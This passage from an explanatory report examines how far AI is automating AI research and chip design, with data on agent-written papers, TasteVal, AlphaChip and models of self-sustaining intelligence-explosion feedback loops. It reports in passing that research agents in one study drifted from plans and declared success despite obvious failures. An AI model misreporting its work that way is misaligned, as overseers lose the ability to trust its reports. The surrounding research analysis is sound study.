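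The agents started with reasonable ideas, which the human reviewers said resembled their own early approaches. The agents tested these ideas on small datasets they picked by hand or generated, and abandoned the ambitious ideas within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed a different approach. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

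Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness. The model used up its $3,000 in just over two days, and again failed to make a new contribution or run large enough experiments. But it found a real dataset for the problem, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied mainly on artificial changes to data.

Twelve of the study's co-authors made predictions before seeing any results, and their median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%. The agents were better at engineering than most of these specialists had expected. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering had predicted that the agent would get stuck in errors it could not resolve.

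Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this. The study could not test Fable 5 properly because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Even if the result holds more widely, it may matter less for AI progress than it seems, since nobody outside AI companies knows how much of their research is open-ended and how much is raising scores on known metrics.

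In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had reported similar failures in January. They built a chain of six agents, each responsible for one stage of research, and tried four times to produce a paper. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI as first author. The agents drifted from their plans when implementation became difficult, lost track of earlier work, and declared success despite obvious failures.

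A single accepted paper is weak evidence that an AI system can do research. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. A developer can also submit many AI-generated papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gives a more favourable account. In September 2026, its authors ran large groups of agents on publicly available models, and had agents using one company's model check work done with another's. They judged that the agents produced research worth attention, and did so faster than the authors could review it. Within the first day of one run, the agents had written more notes than the authors could read in a week. The authors were assessing their own project, without a comparison like Kirgis and colleagues', but the project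 does show that automating research can leave people with more to read and judge.

### The dispute over research taste

Many researchers call what the agents lacked "research taste", which Jaffe and Sherburn define as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. If AI could do everything else, people would still be a bottleneck for recursive self-improvement, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. But researchers disagree about whether AI lacks taste. Kirgis and colleagues could not agree among themselves whether their agents lacked creativity or judgment, or had just become stuck on an early belief.

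Anthropic compared the next steps Claude chose in research sessions with those its researchers chose. According to gentic.news, which summarised the company's *When AI builds itself*, the best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in such a comparison, someone has already chosen the project and brought it to that point. A model could choose good next steps throughout a project that it should have abandoned, which is roughly what went wrong in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Anthropic still judged people better at choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends.

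*TasteVal* measures the design of experiments separately from coding. The model being tested, or a human expert, describes each experiment in words, and a second agent, always Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. They compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem. Experts and models each had 40 hours on one H100. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a compute multiplier of 2.

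The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. Leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the final results, without regard to computing time, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The two measures can diverge because progress on a problem usually slows down. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, a model that is only slightly better can reach the same score in half the time.

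To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the existing literature. It classified none as containing an invented component, and most of the better ones combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either: 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing one and 8% modified one. So although the result is often taken as a mark against AI, it does not show whether people are better at invention. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent a new method.

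The clean score appears to help the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts had worked with the score visible.

This may explain much of the disagreement with Kirgis and colleagues. The model in their main experiment, Opus 4.8, had a multiplier of 0.84 on *TasteVal*, not far below the best experts, but it produced two clearly inadequate papers. In *TasteVal* someone else has chosen the problem and the model can see from its score when an approach is failing, whereas in an open-ended project the agent must decide what counts as success and when to start again. The evidence that AI has caught up with experts is therefore strongest for designing experiments towards a known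 goal, and much weaker for choosing the goal.

### What the developers count

Tests show what an agent can do in a set time, but not how much of a company's work it does. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that outsiders who want to know this depend almost entirely on incomplete information that companies release voluntarily.

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026. Fortune (2026) adds that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The 80% figure does not show who decided what the code should do.

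Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds at its tasks. According to gentic.news, Claude's success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, after rising 50 percentage points. A language model judged these sessions, as Kirgis and colleagues note, so the figure depends on how accurately that model classifies success and failure.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced person several days. This is a much lower bar than replacing a researcher. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

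By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's agent use would cost more than $600 a day, and that of each researcher in the top tenth more than $7,000. These figures measure how much the agents ran, whether or not their work succeeded.

### Why a share is not a speed

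By Amdahl's law, the speedup of a research project, like that of a training run, is limited by the parts that AI doesn't accelerate. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 30 are for writing code, 50 for waiting for experiments and 20 for planning and interpretation. If AI writes 80% of the code instantly, coding is five times as fast and takes 6 days, but the whole project still takes 76 days, so research is only about 1.3 times as fast.

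Waiting can take up far more than half of a research project's time. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a project of about ten weeks in which an agent did the research and people checked on it for one to two hours a day during active phases. About 90% of the time went on training or waiting for a computer, so an agent that thought infinitely fast could have shortened the project by only about 10%. In *Athanor*'s campaign, the agents spent 3.6% of their time reasoning and 87% waiting for jobs.

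An agent that chose better experiments could save much more time. If it needed only half as much computing time to reach the same result, the ten-week project would take 5.5 weeks, making it about 1.8 times as fast. The dispute over taste therefore matters more for the speed of research than the share of code AI writes.

The amount of work can also grow without a matching gain in progress. When code becomes easy to produce, people ask for programs they would not have bothered to write before. Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code, but the median estimate in a poll of 130 research staff was that Claude Mythos Preview increased their output about fourfold. METR surveyed 349 technical workers and found median self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The groups and questions differed, people may misjudge their own productivity, and none of these numbers measures how fast AI improves.

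AI can have a large effect on research while doing a small share of the work. An AI that wrote 5% of the code but found a method that halved the cost of training would contribute more than one that wrote all the routine software. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. They also ask how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, because AI's share of advances does not show whether advances are coming faster.

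## How AI changes chip design

Waiting for experiments can take up most of an AI research project, and better chips shorten the wait. AI systems now help to design those chips. But a new chip takes years to reach a data centre, and AI can speed up only part of that process.

### From specification to data centre

| Stage | What happens | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Engineers decide what the chip must do, how fast and with how much power | The comparison of alternatives |
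| Circuit description | Engineers write the design in a hardware language | Much of the writing and tuning |
| Verification | Engineers test whether the circuit does what the specification demands | Writing tests and tracing faults |
| Physical layout | Software turns the description into logic gates, places them and routes the wires | Placement and the repeated rounds of tuning |
| Tape-out | The company releases the finished layout to the factory | Nothing, as this is a single event |
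| Fabrication | The factory builds the circuits on silicon wafers, layer by layer | Little |
| Packaging | The manufacturer cuts up the wafers and connects the chips to memory and power | Little |
| Installation | The chips go into racks, and engineers write software for them | Mainly the software |

The circuit description, called RTL (register-transfer level), specifies what each part of the chip stores and how those values change at every clock tick. Unlike a software bug, which a developer can patch overnight, a fault in finished silicon may require another manufacturing run, so companies check a design at length before tape-out, when they send it to the factory.

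Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts chip design time at 12 to 24 months for older manufacturing processes and 18 to 36 months for the most advanced ones. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* gives a similar rule of thumb of two to three years from concept to tape-out. Sequoia has a financial interest because it has invested in a company that promises to make chip design faster.

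OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, took much less time. It is an inference chip, which runs trained models rather than training new ones. OpenAI says its own models helped take the chip from design to production in nine months. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from hiring the first team members in mid-2024 to tape-out, which they still call extremely fast. Neither figure shows how much of the speed came from AI. OpenAI's partner Broadcom, an established chip company, handled the silicon implementation.

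Sixteen months from mid-2024 would put tape-out in late 2025. *OpenAI says its 1st custom AI chip surpasses Nvidia systems* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to begin installing the chip by the end of 2026. The steps after tape-out would therefore take about a year, longer than the nine months OpenAI counts for design.

Suppose that designing a chip takes 15 months, and fabricating and installing it takes another 15. If AI cuts design to 3 months, the whole cycle falls from 30 months to 18, which makes it 1.7 times as fast. Even instant design would only make the cycle twice as fast as it was originally.

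Companies also overlap their generations of chips, so new ones can arrive more often than once per cycle. Before OpenAI had installed its first chip, its second was well advanced and work on a third had begun. Overlap does not shorten the wait for any single idea, because a better circuit that a model finds today must still go through the rest of the design, manufacturing and installation before it can help anyone build another model.

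### How AlphaChip places blocks

Google's AlphaChip places macros, which is one step of a chip's physical layout. Macros are large ready-made components, such as memory arrays, that sit in a section of the chip alongside huge numbers of small logic circuits called standard cells. Poor macro positions lengthen the wires, and signals on longer wires take more time and power.

*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng et al., 2023) describes how AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to place macros. AlphaChip first lays a grid over a section of the chip and groups the standard cells into clusters. The agent then places the macros one at a time.

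- The state is what the agent has to go on: the components and their connections, the positions of the macros it has already placed, and the macro that comes next.
- The action is the choice of a grid cell. The macro's centre goes there.
- The reward arrives after the last macro. A conventional method positions the clusters of standard cells, the program calculates a cost for the whole arrangement, and the agent receives the negative of that cost.

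In the version that Cheng and colleagues tested, the cost was

wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion.

Density measures how tightly components are packed, and congestion measures how many wires have to share the same space. The cost function is a proxy for layout quality, because measuring quality directly requires engineers to route every wire with a commercial tool, which is too slow to repeat for each of the agent's attempts.

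On a section with 133 macros, the agent makes 133 choices and gets back one number, so it cannot easily tell which choices were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) therefore criticises AlphaChip for needing too many attempts to learn. Pre-training on other sections may help, because the agent then does not start from nothing. Azalia Mirhoseini, who created AlphaChip with Anna Goldie, considers this ability to learn from experience the main difference between AlphaChip and earlier methods.

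In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, Goldie recalls that Google's chip engineers were almost angry when the two researchers first showed them results. AlphaChip had optimised a simplified measure of wire length that academics use, but the engineers wanted to know about routed wires, timing, power and area. The two groups then developed cost functions and compared them with the results of commercial tools.

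Google used AlphaChip to design four generations of its AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). The TPU team divides a chip into dozens of blocks and assigns each to an engineer or a small team. These engineers could choose AlphaChip's layout or keep their own. Goldie says they chose AlphaChip's layout only if it was better on every measure, and that they used AlphaChip for more of the chip's area in each generation. Some of its layouts were curved or doughnut-shaped, shapes that human designers had considered too complicated or risky.

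### The dispute over the *Nature* paper

The Google team claimed in *Nature* in June 2021 that the method produced layouts in under six hours that were at least as good as human ones on all key measures. The team also claimed that it beat simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that help. Early in the search, simulated annealing also accepts some changes that hurt, to avoid getting stuck.

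Other researchers at Google disputed this in a 2022 study known as *Stronger Baselines*, which found that annealing did better when implemented properly. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues then built an open version of Google's method and also found that it performed poorly. Igor Markov published a peer-reviewed analysis that cross-checked both studies. Goldie and her co-authors replied that Cheng's group had skipped pre-training, used too little computing power, perhaps stopped training too early, and tested on older manufacturing technology than Google's. They also objected that the work had not been peer-reviewed. In 2024 they published an addendum to the *Nature* paper clarifying its methods and results, and released a pre-trained model.

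Cheng and colleagues repeated their tests to answer these objections. They used Google's pre-trained model, gave it twice the recommended number of training rounds and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. On BlackParrot, a processor with four cores, they obtained these results in an older 45-nanometre technology:

| Method | Proxy cost (lower is better) | Routed wire (human = 1) | Power | Time taken |
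|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.97 | 1.28 | 4.57 W | 64 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.88 | 1.12 | 4.51 W | 11 hours |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 1.02 | 0.89 | 4.43 W | 20 minutes |
| Human expert | 1.26 | 1.00 | 4.47 W | Under 12 hours |

The human expert's layout has the worst proxy cost in the table, but when finished it needs less wire and less power than AlphaChip's. An agent that learns from the proxy cost cannot detect this difference. Google's engineers had raised this problem years earlier, but the cost function they helped write did not fully solve it, at least for this design.

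Cheng and colleagues' other results, from nine combinations of design and manufacturing technology, were more mixed. Annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven, but AlphaChip did better in six on a measure of how far signals miss their deadlines. On the two largest designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases. The commercial tool produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine combinations.

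Cheng and colleagues are a party to the dispute, but they have published their data and scripts. They say Google had still not released everything needed to reproduce the *Nature* results by November 2025. Outsiders therefore cannot test how well AlphaChip works on TPU blocks after training on earlier TPU blocks, where Goldie reports growing gains. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts work, but the claim that it generally outperforms human experts and older methods looks weak on the public evidence.

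### Language models that write circuits

AlphaChip places a chip's components, while a language model can change the components themselves by rewriting the RTL. This is similar to speeding up a kernel. The existing circuit defines what the new one must do, and software can check that the two behave alike and estimate the new circuit's speed, area and power.

Novikov and colleagues report an early example in which AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication. Google's chip designers checked the change and accepted it for an upcoming TPU. The practical gain was probably small, since tools used later in Google's design process independently found the same simplification.

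OpenAI has reported larger gains on its Jalapeño chip, where it began using o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in early 2025. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI's team estimates that the models' proposals cut the area of the standard cells by about 13% in the chip's vector unit and 10% in its matrix unit. The optimised circuits worked in the manufactured chip. The estimates cover only the logic in those two units, not the whole chip.

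OpenAI then applied its models to AMD's chips. It reports improvements of up to 14% in a combined measure of power, performance and area on AMD's main graphics processor, compared with circuits that AMD had already optimised heavily. OpenAI estimates that this is about a year of ordinary progress, made in less than five months. The 14% is the best case, and OpenAI does not explain how it weighs power against speed and area. AMD has sent the factory a design that includes some of the changes. That decision is stronger evidence than the percentage, because a chip company has little reason to risk an expensive production run on changes it does not believe in.

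For each rewrite, OpenAI's model used tools from Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, to verify that the circuit behaved as before. This works only when there is an old circuit to compare with. If the design is new, someone has to specify the correct behaviour, and a mistake in that specification can pass every test that an engineer or a model derives from it.

OpenAI also ran a test on two small open-source processor cores, in which five models tried to raise the number of instructions a core could execute per second. A design that failed a correctness check scored zero. All five models did better when they designed a core from written requirements than when they improved an existing one. OpenAI says this is partly because a model starting from scratch could leave out features that did little for the score, such as extra instructions and performance counters. The rules allowed a core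 to grow to 16 times its original area, which no manufacturer would accept, and OpenAI estimated clock speeds without a physical layout.

### Processors designed by agents

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that designed a small processor from start to finish. Given 219 words of requirements, the agent produced a layout ready for the factory in 12 hours. It wrote the circuit description and the tests, traced its own errors and revised the design until signals arrived in time at 1.48 GHz. On a standard benchmark, the processor is about as fast as an Intel Celeron from 2011. *CHIA* (2026) lists a follow-up report from the same team. According to that report's title, an agent took 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models.

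These results come from the system's own developers, and the processor existed only as a layout file. It measured 70 micrometres on each side. A large AI chip of 800 square millimetres has about 160,000 times that area, although much of it consists of copies of the same units. The short design time is therefore weak evidence of how long an agent would need to design a commercial AI chip, where many units must work together and a single fault may be very expensive.

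Other projects keep people more involved. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025), agents designed simple processors with guidance from engineers, especially during debugging and when turning the code into gates. Each processor took around a million tokens. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, suggested directions, approved the work and decided when to stop, while agents did the detailed design.

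That second project tested its designs on an FPGA, a chip with circuits that engineers can reconfigure without a factory. Its records list 115 simulations by the worker agents, 40 FPGA implementations and 4 runs on the physical board. Designers get fewer attempts at each step towards real hardware, and very few at fabrication.

The start-up Architect Labs claims that its agents designed Frostbite, a processor with a new instruction set that exposes which parts of a program can run at the same time. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as an existing processor core across 25 programs. The ratio was 6.02 on the ten programs used to tune the design and 3.83 on the other fifteen, so tuning explains some of the advantage, but far from all of it.

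The figures come from simulation, and Architect Labs says it cannot name the rival core for legal reasons. The rival is also a simple "in-order" core, which executes instructions in the order they arrive, whereas fast laptop and server processors rearrange them. People chose the programs that Frostbite had to run well. The agents' first plan was 141 pages long and contained many physically impossible numbers. The team deleted it once the agents had produced a first circuit description. Architect Labs now uses specifications written in a language that translates into Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, because English leaves too much room for error.

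### Ricursive Intelligence's claim

Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to extend their approach from placement to the rest of chip design. In its launch statement, Ricursive Intelligence (2025) set out an explicit plan for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs chips that train more advanced AI. Goldie says the company's approach shortens design "from years to weeks" (quoted in Peddie, *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*). Investors have put $335 million into the company, at a valuation of $4 billion.

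The company has published little evidence for this claim. In early 2026, CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* noted that Ricursive had neither a commercial chip nor public benchmarks. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* later presented a language model, a variant of which powers the company's chip-design platform. The announcement gives the model's coding scores but no chip-design results.

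The scope of the claim is also unclear. In its launch statement, Ricursive refers to every stage of design, but Elektroniktidningen's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* places the company's work after specification, circuit description and verification, in the stages that turn a finished description into a layout. Even if those stages took only weeks, the whole design would take longer because the earlier stages would still be needed.

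Goldie expects fast design to change which chips are worth making. Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) reports her argument that a company must be extremely selective when a design takes six months to two years, but could make custom chips for all kinds of uses if a design took a week. Cost may prevent this even if a design takes only a week. Sequoia Capital estimates that designing a chip for a 3-nanometre process costs $600 million to $650 million, of which 50% to 70% is human labour. If AI did all that labour for free, the rest would still cost $180 million to $325 million.

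### Three loops and their delays

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own development: writing better AI software, improving chip technology, and helping to produce more chips. They measure the room for growth in units of effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently software uses it, and they call their numbers very rough.

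| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI developers | About three months to train a new model, and much less for post-training | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to bring new technology into factories, then many months to make enough chips | 10⁶-fold |
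| Chip production | Everything from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories | Years to build a factory | 10⁵-fold on Earth |

Chip design is the fastest part of the second loop. A factory can often begin making a new design within weeks, whereas a new kind of manufacturing machine must first be built and installed. But a few new chips make little difference to a developer that already has hundreds of thousands of old ones. Davidson and colleagues estimate from the growth of Nvidia's AI revenue that it takes about 12 months to make as many chips as already exist. A developer could benefit sooner by using the new chips for its largest training runs first.

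The delays determine how often improvements can build on each other. In three years, a three-month software loop completes twelve passes, while the 18-month chip cycle from the earlier example completes two. If each software pass brought a 10% gain, the total improvement would be about 3.1-fold. The chip cycle would need a 77% gain per pass to match that.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, chip technology next and chip production last. They put chips after software because much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to another and never reaches AI developers, the tasks are more varied, and hardware experiments need the physical world. The work on circuits in 2025 and 2026 suggests that chip design is closer to software than this implies, because an agent can write RTL and test it entirely on a computer. Their reasons still apply to research on materials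 and manufacturing.

Davidson and colleagues also expect the slower feedback loop, in which AI improves chip design, to revive the faster one, in which AI improves software. Once researchers have found most of the software improvements that suit existing chips, a new kind of chip makes others possible.

### Fitting chips and models to each other

Chip designers have to guess what kind of model their chip will run. When a language model reads a prompt, it can process many tokens at once, and its speed is limited mainly by the chip's arithmetic units. When it writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip spends more of its time fetching numbers from memory. The best balance between arithmetic and memory therefore depends on how people will use the model, and designers must choose that balance long before they know.

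Mirhoseini argues that chips and models can't develop together because AI methods change faster than anyone can design a chip. For now, much of the adjustment consists of developers adapting models to existing chips. Ricursive itself chose Ripple's architecture to run efficiently on Nvidia's hardware. If chip design took a few months, a developer could decide on a new kind of model and a chip for it at roughly the same time. The developer could add circuits for an operation the model uses constantly, or leave out number formats it never needs.

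ETN's *OpenAI optimoi ensimmäisen oman piirinsä tekoälyagenteille* describes how OpenAI designed the arithmetic, memory, network connections and software of its Jalapeño chip together, to reduce the time spent moving data. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, the company also designed the chip so that AI could program it. For selected parts of a language model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on the chip as code by human engineers. This can make a new chip useful sooner, since a chip without good low-level code wastes much of its speed.

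In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. As Avcıoğlu points out, OpenAI did not test it against Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. The comparison also cannot show how much of the gain came from designing everything together rather than from AI-written circuits or a newer design. Because Jalapeño only runs models, it would contribute to the next model indirectly, for example by running research agents or generating the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs.

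A chip designed closely around one kind of model loses much of its value if researchers switch to another. Shan and colleagues were surprised that OpenAI had designed Jalapeño to perform well across all parts of inference instead of specialising it for one. Faster design would reduce the risk, but even with an 18-month cycle, designers would have to predict what models will need a year and a half ahead, and for as long as the chip stays in use after that.

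## When a feedback loop sustains itself

AI now helps to write training code, run experiments and design chips, and the results help developers build better AI. Feedback loops like this are common. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the older example of computer chips, which run the tools that engineers use to design better chips. But progress in such a loop accelerates by itself only if each improvement helps research by more than it makes the next improvement harder to find. Economists modeled this balance decades before AI could do research.

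### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant, its central equation is

*Ȧ* = *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β).

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *Ȧ* is its increase per year, and *R* is research effort. The exponent λ is at most one, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is higher if good ideas quickly become harder to find.

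Suppose both exponents are one, so that *Ȧ* = *R*. A research team of constant size adds the same amount to efficiency every year, taking it from 1 to 2, 3 and 4. The yearly growth rate falls from 100% to 50% and then 33%. To keep it at 100%, the team would have to double in size every year. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors follow this pattern, in which a steady growth rate takes ever more research.

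Dividing the equation by *A* gives a growth rate of *R*^λ / *A*^β. This rate stays constant only if *R*^λ and *A*^β grow equally fast, which happens when efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, *r*. If efficiency doubles twice each time research effort doubles, *r* is 2.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what changes when AI does all the research. The amount of AI labour is the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it. If computing power stays fixed, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes

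*Ȧ* = constant × *A*^(1+λ−β).

Growth accelerates if the exponent is above one, which means λ is larger than β and *r* is above one. Ord points out that this model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Since AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent, he regards the model as something of a lower bound.

In the following two examples, λ is one and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

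| | *r* = 1.25 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | 1.74 times | 2.38 times |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 14.3 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 17.0 months |
| First ten doublings together | 70 months | 295 months |
| All further doublings | Before month 93 | Never complete |

Every doubling of efficiency also doubles AI labour. With *r* at 1.25, each doubling requires 1.74 times as much work as the last but has twice the labour, so it takes 87% as long. The doubling times add up to about 93 months, by which time efficiency would be infinite if nothing intervened. With *r* at 0.8, the work grows faster than the labour, so each doubling takes 19% longer than the last.

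After three years, efficiency has risen about 12-fold in the accelerating case and 6-fold in the slowing one. An observer who knew only that progress was fast could not easily tell the two cases apart this early.

In practice people still do much of the research, so a gain in efficiency does not raise research effort one for one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the loop into three parts. Progress accelerates by itself if the return to research, times the response of research effort to capability, times the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, exceeds one:

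*r* × *s* × *c* > 1.

Both responses are elasticities. A 1% rise in capability raises research effort by *s*%, and a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by *c*%. The loop strength is *r* × *s* × *c*. In the two examples above, *s* × *c* is one, so the loop strength equals *r*. If a 1% gain in efficiency raised research effort by only 0.5%, *r* would have to exceed 2 for the loop to sustain itself.

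### Estimates of the return to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated *r* for AI software in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They could do this before AI automated research because past work by people shows how much harder improvements become to find. Their *r* is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. This matches the ratio in Jones's model when λ is one.

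Eth and Davidson began with estimates from Epoch AI, which measured research effort by the number of researchers in a field. Epoch's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson considered image recognition the most relevant of these fields, and they report that a preliminary analysis by Epoch suggested a value at least as high for language models.

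These figures mostly cover the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Eth and Davidson thought that improvements made after the main training run might raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and that new abilities could plausibly double it again. This raised their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had made the historical gains while their computing power was growing quickly, and a pure software loop would lack that growth.

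The adjustments are judgments, and they are larger than the gap between Epoch's estimate and one. The final range also covers very different futures. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 24 and 48 months with an *r* of 0.5. With an *r* of 2, all doublings, including the first, fit within 41 months.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden later estimated the value at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Their estimate provides little independent support, since both studies rely heavily on the same work by Epoch.

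An *r* below one doesn't rule out a period of very fast progress. Forethought expects the first AI that can do all AI research to supply far more labour than human researchers, which might shorten the doubling time from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took one month and *r* were 0.7, each later doubling would take about 35% longer than the one before, but software would still improve about 30-fold in just under a year.

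### A calibration for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues used their three-part condition to estimate how close AI development was to accelerating by itself in 2026. They had rough figures for two of the parts.

To estimate *r*, they assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Research effort here includes computing power for experiments as well as people. Because the two growth rates are equal, *r* is about 1.

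To estimate *c*, they compared models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the computation used to train them. On average, doubling the training computation adds about 4.5 ECI points. They assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount, since it doubles what a developer gets from each unit of computation. In their units, this gives a *c* of 6.5. Changing the size of an ECI point would change *c* but not the loop strength, because *s* would change by the opposite factor.

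They had almost no direct evidence for *s*, so they calculated how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. The threshold is 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, so one more ECI point must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

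For comparison, they used the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show any gain from AI. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point:

ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.087, and 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56.

These figures give a loop strength of 0.56, so progress would not accelerate by itself. To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to make research about 12 times as productive.

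A loop of strength 0.56 could still speed up AI progress. In Jones's model, if inputs from outside the loop grow at a constant rate, progress eventually becomes about 2.3 times (1/(1 − 0.56)) as fast as it would be without the loop. It then levels off at that speed instead of continuing to accelerate.

### How reliable the calibration is

The result depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several others, and putting them into the same calculation gives very different loop strengths:

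| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | *r* | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining small models | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining frontier models | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining (used in the calibration) | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.10 | 1.18 |

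The highest estimate would put AI development above the threshold. However, the table assumes that research effort triples each year, and recent growth may have been faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If that greatly increased research effort, *r* would be lower. The formula for *r* also assumes steady growth, so it becomes less accurate if AI starts to accelerate progress.

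Cunningham and colleagues consider *c* the best measured of the three parts, but the estimate assumes that better algorithms and more computation are interchangeable. The difference between small and frontier models in the table casts doubt on that assumption. Some new algorithms may bring their full benefit only in larger training runs. If so, an efficiency gain would raise capability by less than 6.5 when computing power stays fixed.

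The least reliable input is *s*. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. The gain was also reported by users of Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8.

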